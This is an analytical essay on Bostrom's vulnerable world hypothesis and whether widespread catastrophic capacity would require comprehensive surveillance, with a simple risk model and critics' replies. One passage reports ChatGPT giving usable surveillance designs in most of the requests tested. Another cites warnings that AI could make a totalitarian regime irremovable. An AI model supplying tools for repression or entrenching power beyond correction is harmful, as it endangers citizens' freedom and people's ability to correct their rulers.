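# Would widespread capacity for catastrophic action require centralised surveillance?

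## The question, its terms and a simple model of the risk

If technology let many individuals or small groups cause mass destruction, some argue, a society could survive only by watching everyone. Philosophers, technologists and security researchers have debated versions of this claim for about a quarter of a century. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. Bostrom leaves open whether this is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

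### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had found instead that anyone could make one from glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

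Szilard tries secrecy first. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he has to tell them the secret. If he keeps it to himself, few will listen. Meanwhile, ordinary progress in physics keeps lowering the skill needed to find the trick, until any inventive science student could find it.

So he recruits Albert Einstein, and together they persuade President Roosevelt, much as they did in fact. The real result was the Manhattan Project, but suppose the government instead bans nuclear physics outside its own secure laboratories. It has to defend the ban in court and to the public without explaining its purpose. University physics departments close, and the people who have to leave are fascinated by the question of what could be so dangerous. They discuss it, and some of them work out the answer. A few tell colleagues to show that they know. Someone who thinks the ban is wrong publishes.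 A laboratory employee accidentally reveals something and a spy takes it abroad, where physicists would have made the discovery anyway.

The remaining option is to control the materials. No modern economy can do without metal. A government could ban glassmaking and seize panes and batteries, but broken glass would lie about for decades and people would hide batteries. Bostrom supposes that the political will for such a ban arrives only after several cities have been destroyed, and that more are destroyed afterwards by nihilists, extortionists, people with a grievance and people who just wanted to see what would happen. The state then punishes possession of forbidden materials with penalties as harsh as execution on the spot, and enforces the ban with paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. This is his optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, order breaks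 down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can put together a bomb from the ruins. The knowledge survives, and becomes dangerous again as soon as somebody relearns how to make sheet glass and electricity.

Surveillance enters Bostrom's scenario late, as a way to enforce a ban on materials. Inspectors at a few sites can enforce a ban on something rare, but enforcing a ban on window glass would require watching every house. The need for surveillance therefore depends a good deal on Bostrom's stipulations: the idea is easy to find, the ingredients are everywhere, and nothing protects a city once somebody has built the bomb. Changing any one of these may change the conclusion. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, thought a crude bomb alarmingly simple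 to build for anybody who already had the plutonium. Nobody knows an easy way to make plutonium, and an international treaty regime controls its distribution. On Taylor's view, the real world came within one ingredient of Bostrom's scenario, and states have guarded that ingredient without watching everyone. By Bostrom's count, nine states have nuclear weapons, and he knows of no non-state group believed ever to have had one.

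The worry is older than Bostrom's paper. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, described it in a magazine essay, *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy argued that the weapons of the twentieth century required rare materials, protected information or large-scale activity. He expected that knowledge alone would be enough for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought self-replication made the danger worse, because an organism can copy itself while a bomb goes off only once. The astronomer Martin Rees warned on the website Edge, in *2001: What Now?* (2001), that thousands or even millions of people would soon be able to start epidemics.

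In *Our Final Hour* (2003), Rees imagined a doomsday machine with "millions of independent fingers on the button", where one person's irrationality or mistake would kill everyone. He suspected that such a world would be too unstable ever to come about, like a very tall house of cards. But he expected that individuals would much sooner, perhaps within a decade, be able to cause harm on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks. That forecast is hard to check because there is little evidence of a power that nobody uses.

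### Capacity, surveillance and monitoring

Catastrophic capacity is the practical ability of a person or small group to cause mass death or the breakdown of a society. Someone who understands how a weapon works but cannot get the materials, make it function or deliver it does not have this capacity.

The harm that people could cause also varies in scale. Bostrom defines civilisational devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Destroying one city would fall far short of that. He thinks most cities might well survive in a world where a team of five semi-skilled people could build a single small, bulky nuclear device in a year. If the same team could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from one release, he expects civilisation would fall within a few years. A very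 easy way of doing moderate harm can be as dangerous as a moderately easy way of doing extreme harm, because hundreds of attackers acting independently may each destroy a city.

Comprehensive surveillance means continuous monitoring of everyone's activities by a state or another central authority. Bostrom's example is a compulsory wearable device with cameras and microphones. Targeted monitoring covers only the particular materials, equipment, services or places that a catastrophic act would need, such as orders for synthetic DNA or the staff of certain laboratories. It can still be intensive. A laboratory might have a camera over every bench, though its staff would not be monitored outside work. The distinction holds only while the list of targets is short. In the easy nukes world, where the list includes glass and batteries, targeted monitoring would amount to comprehensive surveillance.

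Arguments about surveillance also tend to conflate how much a system watches, who holds the data and who may act on it. These can vary independently. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez on a country with compulsory cameras in every home that officials may switch on only with a warrant. This system covers every home but limits officials' authority to use it. Sanchez's point is that the cameras would be hard to remove and very useful to a bad government. Conversely, a state might fit devices only to people on a list of suspects, which means far less watching, but let one officer lock them up on a hunch.

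Bostrom describes a variant in which software picks out suspicious footage, removes identifying details and sends it to a hundred randomly chosen citizens. The authorities see the original only if at least ten of them want a closer look. This is a crude example of what he calls structured transparency, which means designing an information system so that each party learns only what it needs and several parties must consent to its use.

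Nielsen writes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the median citizen, yet Apple, Google, Microsoft and the American National Security Agency seem to him to have done individuals surprisingly little harm. He presents this impression as a puzzle. It tells us little about what a worse government would do with the same data, but it suggests that the danger depends on more than the quantity of data.

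"Centralised" refers to who holds the data and who acts on it. A person could therefore reject centralised surveillance and still accept a great deal of surveillance that no single body controls.

### A model with four factors

Whether any of these arrangements is good enough depends on how many people have the capacity and how often they try to use it. A short formula keeps track of this:

yearly rate of catastrophe = E × P × (1 − q) × s

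E is the number of people capable of catastrophic action, P is each person's chance of attempting it in a given year, q is the share of attempts that somebody intercepts, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds if nobody intercepts it. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses a related but simpler model with only E and P, and counts better defences as a reduction in E.

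If catastrophes occur at a constant rate of r per year, the chance of getting through t years without one is e^(−rt). The median survival time, at which this chance falls to one half, is about 0.69/r years.

If s is 1, every attempt that gets through succeeds. Let P be 1 in 10 million a year, a value that is only illustrative and that nobody has measured. Over fifty adult years, a given person then has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of ever trying. With 100,000 capable people and no interception, the rate of catastrophe is 100,000 × 1/10,000,000, or 1 per cent a year, and the median survival time is about 69 years. For a median of 1,000 years, the rate must fall to about 0.07 per cent a year, which requires intercepting about 93 per cent of attempts.

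| People with the capacity (E) | Expected attempts per year | Median survival with no interception | Interception needed for a median of 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | about 6,900 years | none |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | about 69 years | about 93% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | about 7 years | about 99.3% |
| 10 million | 1 | about 8 months | about 99.93% |

In the last row, ten million capable people make about a thousand attempts in a thousand years. To reach the 1,000-year median, the authorities would have to miss fewer than one of those attempts on average. At the other end, a society with fewer than about 6,900 capable people reaches that median with no interception. Both rows use the same P, so people who disagree about whether surveillance is necessary may be disagreeing about E.

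The main responses act on different factors. Limits on access to materials, equipment or knowledge lower E. Surveillance raises q. Defence lowers s. Nielsen gives the example of fire, which is much easier to live with where there are fire-retardant materials, fire brigades and building laws, although its chemistry has not changed. Deterrence would lower P, though Bostrom holds that some people would not be deterred even if they were certain to get caught.

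Because the factors multiply, a tenfold improvement in any of them cuts the rate by a factor of ten. Raising interception from 99 to 99.9 per cent has this effect, and so does cutting the number of capable people from ten million to one million. Measures can also be combined. In the last row of the table, reducing E to one million, intercepting 90 per cent of attempts and building defences that defeat nine in ten of the rest would raise the median from eight months to roughly 690 years, although no single measure would be close to 99.93 per cent effective. Anyone who claims that only comprehensive surveillance would be enough has to explain why E and s will not change that much.

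The formula leaves out the harm that surveillance itself may do. If a system cut the yearly rate of catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.07 per cent but created a yearly chance of lasting tyranny close to 1 per cent, it would mostly replace one danger with another. People who think comprehensive surveillance is the greater danger can accept every number in the table and still reject the system.

It leaves out accidents as well, unless P covers them, as it does in Sotos's version. Rees worried about error as much as malice, and a system that looks for signs of intent would miss careless technicians. The formula also treats the first success as the catastrophe, which suits a pathogen able to kill billions. For easy nukes, the result is a number of cities destroyed per year. With the same P and nothing to stop them, a billion capable people would destroy about a hundred cities a year.

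The model's strongest assumptions are that the actors are independent and identical. Bostrom gives a reason to doubt their independence. After one attack, everyone would know that such attacks are possible and imitators would follow, so P would jump.

The assumption that people are alike is also doubtful. Those who evade interception may be the most careful and competent, in which case s is higher for them than for attackers in general and the formula underestimates the risk. Some people may acquire the capacity because they mean to use it. Sotos points out that one capable person who is certain to act is enough to cause a catastrophe, however harmless everyone else is, and suggests giving each subgroup its own E and P.

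The likeliest kind of attacker may also change as a technology gets easier to use. *Who Should We Fear More*, a paper on biological risk, models an attack as a chain of steps, any of which an actor may fail. In this model, when the chain is long, the likeliest attacker is a powerful actor such as a state, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors become the likelier attackers. Surveillance of private citizens would do little about powerful actors.

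## The view that only comprehensive surveillance would be enough

Bostrom arrives at surveillance by elimination. He supposes that a technology has given a great many people the ability to cause a catastrophe, and finds that each of the other ways of preventing disaster would fail in some case. That leaves a state that watches people closely enough to stop them while they are still preparing. In terms of the model above, he argues that nobody can count on keeping E or s low, so q has to be almost 1.

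### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which he puts down to luck, and it cannot put a ball back once it has drawn one. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if invention continues, devastation becomes extremely likely at some point unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition".

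That phrase is his name for the present world order, which he defines by three features:

- Limited preventive policing. No state can watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act. Nearly everyone condemns murder, for example, and murders still happen.
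- Limited global governance. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives. Many people and states pursue money, power, status or convenience. A few people, the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Either would be far outside modern experience. Today 15 per cent of humanity is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent at most, and most of the loss was over within a few years. Bostrom still sets the threshold well short of extinction, because he wants to know when the danger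 would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He presumes that even people who are highly suspicious of government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

The hypothesis alone does not establish a need for surveillance, because a world could leave the default condition by changing any of its three features, including people's motives. The case for surveillance also requires a kind of danger that comes from private individuals and a reason to think that milder measures would not contain it.

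### Where the danger comes from individuals

Bostrom calls that kind of danger a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive the technology is, the less easy it has to be to use. If the five-person team from the previous section can make one small nuclear bomb with a year of work ("moderately easy nukes"), the technology may not qualify, but it does if the team can make a pathogen that can kill billions ("moderately easy bio-doom"), because fewer teams have to succeed. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks both would probably have used them. Two such groups could destroy a few cities with moderately easy nukes, whereas either one alone could kill billions with the pathogen.

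Watching private citizens would do much less about Bostrom's other types. In a Type-2a vulnerability, states or other powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating. He imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track, so that whichever side struck first could disarm the other. Perfect control over citizens would not restrain their government, and he notes that the bloodiest wars depended on states that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. Type-2b covers damage that builds up from many small acts, as in a much worse version of global warming. Polluters can usually pay afterwards and it hardly matters if a few escape, so the main difficulty is getting states to agree on rules. In a Type-0 vulnerability, well-meaning people set off a disaster by accident, for example through a physics experiment with a hidden risk. Bostrom's case for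 surveillance therefore rests almost entirely on Type-1, while Types 2a and 2b make his case for global governance.

### Eliminating the alternatives

Giving up technology altogether would mean ending inventive activity almost everywhere. Bostrom considers this unrealistic and thinks the resulting stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He is much more sympathetic to giving up particular lines of research. Laser isotope separation, for instance, could allow smaller plants to enrich uranium with less energy, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would outweigh the danger of making bombs easier to build. He also favours differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first, or soon after. Even delaying a dangerous technology by a month might matter if each month without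 a defence carries a significant risk. But changing the order of arrival helps little if the defence is far harder to develop than the weapon, or if attackers keep the advantage however advanced technology becomes.

Changing people's motives would have to work almost perfectly. If one person anywhere can end civilisation, the apocalyptic residual has to shrink to zero. Bostrom suggests that halving it might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, whereas in the previous section's model halving P halves the yearly rate of catastrophe. His estimate is lower because he does not know how destructive the technology will be. It might allow an average person to kill a million people, ten million, a billion or everyone, and he treats these as roughly equally likely. The number of attackers needed for devastation could therefore lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Halving the residual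 changes the outcome only if the number needed falls between the new size and the old one. Otherwise there would still be enough attackers, or there were already too few. A factor of two covers just 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is about 8 per cent of the nearly four orders between a million deaths and the whole of humanity.

He does see a use for this approach early on. For several years, a new technique may require specialised equipment and training that put it beyond an average person. While only staff at certain laboratories can use it, screening job applicants there could noticeably reduce the risk and allow time for a more lasting solution.

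Bostrom regards censorship as a temporary measure at best, because secrecy cannot prevent rediscovery. American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as "born secret" since 1946, whoever comes up with it, but most secrecy systems exist to protect military and intelligence secrets and do not cover dangerous science in general. He thinks scientists' debate over whether to withhold certain results on avian flu may have drawn more attention to them than quiet publication would have. A journal editor who rejects a paper cannot stop its author from posting it on a personal website. He concedes that the record he surveys may be biased towards failures, because a successful suppression might leave no public trace.

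Bostrom thinks controls on materials and equipment work well against some threats, but not when the ingredients are as common as the glass and batteries in his "easy nukes" scenario. Deterrence can work on anyone who minds getting caught, but he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which today would mean over 8,000 people. Greater caution among scientists would not stop any of them, and risk assessment helps only if it leads someone to take another measure.

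The strongest part of Bostrom's case is that surveillance combined with interception does not have these particular weaknesses. It can work even when the dangerous knowledge is public, the ingredients are common household items, and the attackers do not care what happens to them afterwards.

### The High-tech Panopticon

His illustration takes its name from the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a guard could see into every cell. In it, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag sends encrypted video and audio to data centres, where software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If the software detects suspicious activity, it passes the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask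 the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or armed police. People may take off the tag only in places with adequate sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles.

Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, as a reminder of the other uses such a system could have. His protections include software that blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Other software and human supervisors check the officers for abuse. Encryption would not stop the authorities, since the cameras would show what people type and what appears on their screens.

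He gives an example of the cost rather than an estimate. If the system cost $140 per person per year, he writes, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. With roughly 8.3 billion people and annual world output of about $120 trillion at market exchange rates, the total would now be about $1.16 trillion, or 0.97 per cent of output. The share is below 1 per cent whenever output per head exceeds $14,000, which it now does only slightly.

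The $140 would have to cover the tag, the data connection, the computing and the staff. Employing one person at $14,000 for every hundred people watched would use up the whole budget, so almost all the watching would have to be automatic. The trend since 2019 has favoured Bostrom on this point. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes AI dramatically reducing the cost and labour of surveillance at scale, and Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, writes that the technology for industrial-scale observation already exists and is widely used. But the opening scenario in Ball's article involves American agencies matching social media accounts to commercial datasets. Interpreting continuous video and audio from everyone alive is a much larger job, so $140 remains an assumption.

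Bostrom thinks the system would plausibly save money overall at this price, even without counting any catastrophe it prevented. If it worked as intended, it would nearly eliminate many forms of crime and greatly reduce the cost of police, courts and prisons.

He thinks a society might adopt it gradually or after a shock. People might accept more and more monitoring because it is convenient or catches child abusers, until one more step completes the system. If a few great cities were destroyed, he expects there would be strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A government might then detain anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting such an attack, according to some unreliable set of indicators.

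### Building it before the danger appears

Bostrom thinks a government that waits for a specific threat before building a surveillance system might well be too late. For example, a leading laboratory might publish a paper, and a week later a blogger who wants more readers might explain how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. The authorities might then have only days or even hours to respond, while a reliable system of universal surveillance would take many years to build, not counting the time needed to win political support.

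He does not expect fear to speed things up enough. For decades both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could start at any moment. Eliminating most of their weapons would have greatly reduced the risk and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet they managed only limited disarmament. This is better evidence about treaties than about domestic policing, where he sees state capacity growing much faster. He also mentions a success, the Montreal Protocol, under which governments dealt with the chemicals destroying the ozone layer.

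He suggests building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused. He admits that a system on standby would do some of the harm of one in full use and might make oppression more likely, a danger he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". But a careful project begun in calm times could pre-empt a worse one begun in a panic, and so might even lower the risk of tyranny. The panicked version might resemble the mass detentions he expects after an attack.

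With only hours or days of warning, however, a standby system would have to be close to the full one. People would already have to be wearing the tags, because there would be no time to hand them out from a warehouse. The software would also have to learn very quickly to recognise preparations for a previously unknown weapon. The timing argument depends on a sudden discovery. If a technique spends several years in the hands of specialists first, as Bostrom thinks some would, governments have time to see the danger coming, though they may still waste that time.

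### One unwilling state

If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, Bostrom writes, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the machinery for continuous surveillance and control of its citizens, or some other equally reliable safeguard. A state might refuse because its constitution protects privacy, and it might be admirably governed in every other way, but he still compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

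In the previous section's model, even a small gap in surveillance would matter. Suppose there are ten million capable people and one attempt a year, and a country with 1 per cent of those people stays outside the system. Even if every other country intercepts every attempt, an average of one attempt per century gets through, and the median survival time is about 69 years. Plotters might also move to that country, which would shorten the survival time. A gap would matter less if the threat were a bomb that destroys one city, because neighbouring countries could at least search what crosses their borders.

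Bostrom therefore concludes that surveillance within states would also require global governance, meaning some power able to make every state take part. For the purposes of the hypothesis, this power need not be a world government or even legitimate. He notes that, in theory, one superpower would suffice if it became dominant enough to impose the scheme on everyone else in an emergency. Readers who accept his case for surveillance against a pathogen of this kind must also accept some such power.

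### How much the argument proves

Bostrom's main conclusion is that civilisation needs both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance to have a *general* ability to withstand whatever black balls may turn up. It does not follow that each dangerous technology would require comprehensive surveillance, and narrower measures might be enough for every one that is actually invented. Bostrom wants the general ability because nobody knows which technology is coming. That is a serious reason, but its weight depends on how likely it is that a technology will arrive that narrower measures could not handle.

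Bostrom's argument by elimination has gaps. He shows that each alternative to surveillance would fail in some possible case, which leaves open how much the alternatives could achieve together. He can reply that they all fail at once in his "easy nukes" scenario, but this is partly because he stipulates that nothing protects the cities. On his account, a vulnerability ends when protective technology makes it reasonably affordable to keep the damage within acceptable limits. He thinks such protection may never exist for nuclear weapons, but he gives no general reason to expect the same of every other technology.

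Surveillance would not pass the same test either. Bostrom says its feasibility depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are and whether they differ from behaviour that people want to allow. If somebody could make the weapon in five minutes with movements that looked like cooking, a freedom tag would record the disaster without preventing it. He claims only that a state making full use of existing technology could plausibly deal with "a considerable chunk" of Type-1 cases, and that surveillance and global governance together would handle most vulnerabilities. The case for surveillance is that it covers more of the possibilities than the alternatives do, which is a weaker claim than that it is the only general solution.

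Bostrom also says that the strength of the reason for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. This overstates the reason for surveillance alone. The hypothesis would be true in a world threatened only by a safe first strike, but governments there would have little reason to watch their citizens. The reason for surveillance depends on the probability that a Type-1 technology will appear that surveillance can contain and other measures cannot. That probability must be lower than the probability of the hypothesis as a whole, and Bostrom gives no figure for either.

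Much of the press coverage of the paper left out his qualifications. He offers a *pro tanto* reason, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and does not set out to prove the hypothesis. He names several dangers of surveillance, including despots who could no longer be overthrown and people too cautious to say anything unusual. He does not weigh these dangers, but he warns readers not to infer that he thinks them weak. The capacity he wants is the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, which is narrower than general social control. In practice, he thinks it might be prudent to start with partial measures, such as better oversight of biotechnology.

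Whether the hypothesis is true remains open. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that a burst of very rapid technological progress would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, but adds that technology can also protect against such risks.

### Persson and Savulescu

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu had earlier started from much the same premise but proposed a different remedy in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011). They expected that perhaps millions of people would gain the power to destroy life on Earth this century, and argued that even a tiny malevolent fraction of a population of billions is too many. They also thought it easier to harm than to help, which, if true, puts defenders at a disadvantage from the start. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, while few ever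 get a chance to save as many. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year campaign that had to reach every country, but they argued that a deliberate release could spread the disease much faster.

Their remedy is moral bioenhancement, which uses genetic or other biological means to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. Bostrom considers this approach unpromising for Type-1 vulnerabilities. By his reasoning, it would have to reach nearly everyone, including the people least likely to want it.

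Surveillance has a smaller place in Persson and Savulescu's work. According to a *Book Review* of their *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they think liberal democracies would have to strengthen security at some cost to one of the basic characteristics of such democracies. They answer one objection to this by denying that anyone has a moral right to privacy, which they define as a person's right that others not acquire true beliefs about them. In *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, they argue that if people had this right, an all-knowing God would violate it constantly and so could not be morally perfect. Since the idea of an all-knowing and morally perfect God seems consistent to them, they conclude that the right does not exist. They accept that the way somebody gets or uses the information can be wrong.

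They still allow legal rights to privacy where these serve the common good. A state may ban stalking, for instance, because people who follow somebody for weeks probably have plans that the victim would oppose. The same reasoning counts against comprehensive surveillance. A state that follows everyone for life is not morally perfect, and its citizens have at least as much reason as a stalking victim to ask what it intends. The argument from God answers an objection to knowledge as such, but not the worry about how that knowledge is used.

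Persson and Savulescu's most extreme example, in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), is the "God Machine", an imaginary computer that monitors every human mind. When somebody is about to decide on murder, torture or rape, the machine changes that person's mind within nanoseconds, without their noticing. It ignores petty theft and tax evasion. An elected assembly could review borderline cases, but the machine would stop it from ever permitting the torture or killing of innocent people. Persson and Savulescu do not expect anyone to build the machine in the foreseeable future. They use it to ask what could justify the revulsion most people feel towards it, and they point out that people already approve of stopping terrorist attacks at the planning stage, which the machine would do very effectively.

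In the model's terms, the machine sets q to 1 and has no staff who might abuse it. These assumptions isolate the question of freedom, but they remove most of the practical difficulties that Bostrom's version would face. Even so, the philosopher Robert Sparrow objected in *Better living through chemistry* (2013) that people could be unfree under such a machine without it ever intervening, because somebody would still hold power over them.

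Others have since taken up parts of the case, with similar reservations. Transpolitica's *Trustable monitoring* lists several measures, including countermeasures, giving people less reason to want destruction, and watching for signs of plans to use weapons of mass destruction. It acknowledges that the watching could be deeply intrusive. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) expects that technology for building objects atom by atom would make surveillance more powerful. This could deter bioterrorism and illegal work on nuclear weapons, but it could also help a totalitarian regime suppress every revolt. The analysis does not decide whether the benefits would outweigh the harms, because that depends on the value of mass surveillance itself.

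## The view that comprehensive surveillance is the greater danger

People who reject comprehensive surveillance can accept that the capacity for catastrophic action might spread. They argue that surveillance brings its own danger, which may be harder to undo, because survivors can rebuild a destroyed city while people may have no way to remove rulers who watch everyone.

### A tyranny without rivals

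In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were so short-lived. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and Maoist China changed from within, after their founders died and less committed successors took over. Caplan thinks a regime must solve the problem of succession to last, and that outside rivals make this hard. He explains in Econlib's *What the Future Holds* that a totalitarian state that shuts out the rest of the world falls dangerously far behind it. If the state stays open, its future leaders see how people live elsewhere and may lose faith in the system.

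No foreign army could defeat a totalitarian world government, and there would be no freer country to envy or keep up with. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the main political danger, and anything that helps solve the succession problem the main technological one. Comprehensive surveillance would plausibly help solve it, because leaders could identify doubters long before promoting them. Bostrom's remedy for a pathogen that kills billions combines the two dangers, since it needs both continuous surveillance and a power able to impose it on every state.

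Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He lowers the estimate to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if the number falls to one. He admits that these figures are guesses, but they show how much of the danger he attributes to political unification.

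In a post for Econlib (2008), Caplan worried that "overblown doomsday worries" would become the rationale for world government, though he also wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. He concludes from the history of totalitarianism that moderation and inaction are underrated, because few problems turned out to be as intolerable as people thought at the time. This is good advice about exaggerated dangers, but it would not help in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, where inaction means losing more cities.

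The overview *Stable totalitarianism* considers the scenario fairly unlikely because it requires several unlikely steps. A regime would have to dominate much of the world, either by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. But whoever captured a worldwide surveillance system would already have much of the reach and means of control they needed, so the low odds of building these from nothing offer little reassurance.

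*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that governments might respond to AI misuse with intense surveillance and by keeping AI in the hands of a trusted minority, and that this could produce a totalitarian regime that AI then makes impossible to remove. Permanence could be a problem even without a tyrant. The paper adds that AI could also lock in the moral defects of its time. If people had trained powerful systems in the 1960s, many would have seen no problem with building in that decade's values. Bostrom wants a state to be able to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, but large majorities have strongly opposed acts that later generations consider harmless.

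### Turnkey totalitarianism

Julian Sanchez, whose example of compulsory home cameras Bostrom quotes, grants that officials may scrupulously obey the law on warrants for many years. He worries that their successors might misuse the cameras out of panic, malice or overconfidence in their judgment of the public good. Such a system is "turnkey" because a would-be dictator no longer has to recruit informers or compile files. In the High-tech Panopticon, changing the software's definition of suspicious activity from assembling a bomb to attending a meeting might be enough.

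A recent experiment shows that it can be hard to tell from a technical description which of the two uses is intended. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), researchers asked ChatGPT directly for help with surveillance and got usable guidance in 33 of 55 cases, including infrastructure designs, methods of profiling individuals and monitoring code. A request for a system that recognises faces on 500 camera feeds at once does not sound malicious, but a repressive government could use the resulting design. The experiment tested what ChatGPT would answer, not whether anyone could run a police state using the answers.

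One of Bostrom's replies is to build in structured transparency. He thinks there might be no fundamental barrier to a system that does its official job well and is also "somewhat resistant" to other uses, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this. Dividing control among several parties protects against a rogue officer, but much less against a government that can replace all of those parties, which is the kind of government Sanchez has in mind.

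He also argues that a careful system built in calm times could pre-empt a worse one built in a panic. If so, the fair comparison is between those two systems, and a world without surveillance may not be an option.

Bostrom's reply works only if the careful system would keep its safeguards after an attack. A panicking government that already had cameras everywhere would have little reason to build a second system, since it could remove the restrictions on the first. The careful system might then bring about the bad outcome sooner. The reply is more convincing where a limited system would prevent the attack that would cause the panic, or where courts and rival parties are strong enough to keep the restrictions in place afterwards.

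His last reply is that even if the project raised the overall risk of totalitarianism, the extra risk might be worth accepting for the protection the project provides. That depends on the sizes of the two risks, which are compared at the end of this section.

### Whether repression creates attackers

Bostrom says little about how people come to belong to the apocalyptic residual. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that its membership constantly changes and that totalitarianism adds to it. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, she sees Red Guards beat her father to death, and the authorities then send her to a labour brigade. Years later, at a secret military radio base, she receives an alien message urging humanity to keep silent, but she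 replies and invites the aliens to invade.

Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism has radicalised a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. Some people embrace the nihilism of a totalitarian ideology, while others come to despise humanity because of what a regime did to them. He fears a vicious circle in which stronger surveillance leads to creeping totalitarianism, which radicalises more people and increases the danger that surveillance was supposed to reduce.

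In the four-factor model from the first section, repression would raise the rate of attempts, P, while surveillance raises the share intercepted, q. A system that intercepts 90 per cent of attempts still lowers the total risk unless P rises more than tenfold. A smaller rise could still matter if the system intercepts barely enough attempts to meet a safety target. With ten million capable people, doubling P would raise the interception needed for a 1,000-year median from about 99.93 to about 99.97 per cent, halving the share of attempts that the authorities could miss.

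Ćirković's evidence for the effect comes mostly from a novel, and he calls for research on whether it occurs in the real world. The novel itself is mixed evidence, because Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire who turned against humanity because of radical environmentalism, not a totalitarian state. People who suffer under a regime may also want to destroy only that regime. For now the effect is a plausible hypothesis, and its size is unknown.

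He accepts that something like the High-tech Panopticon might be necessary if we are unlucky, but he wants to know how much other measures could achieve first. These include deradicalisation and a map of possible technologies and their dependencies, so that people could identify black balls before they are drawn. A map that gave years of warning would weaken Bostrom's case for building surveillance in advance. But it would also show an attacker where to look, so its makers would face the same secrecy problem as Szilard in the "easy nukes" story.

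### When strong governance fails

A powerful system can do great harm without becoming a dictatorship. Bostrom acknowledges that a world government might become rigid or drift away from the public interest. It could also be a single point of failure. Separate countries can learn from one another's mistakes, but a world government captured by a harmful ideology or a special interest might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

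Bostrom said almost nothing about these downsides because he thought they were already well known. The economist Robin Hanson (2018) objected in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post responding to an early version of the paper. He argued that if Bostrom looks for new reasons to want more governance, somebody should look just as hard for new reasons to want less.

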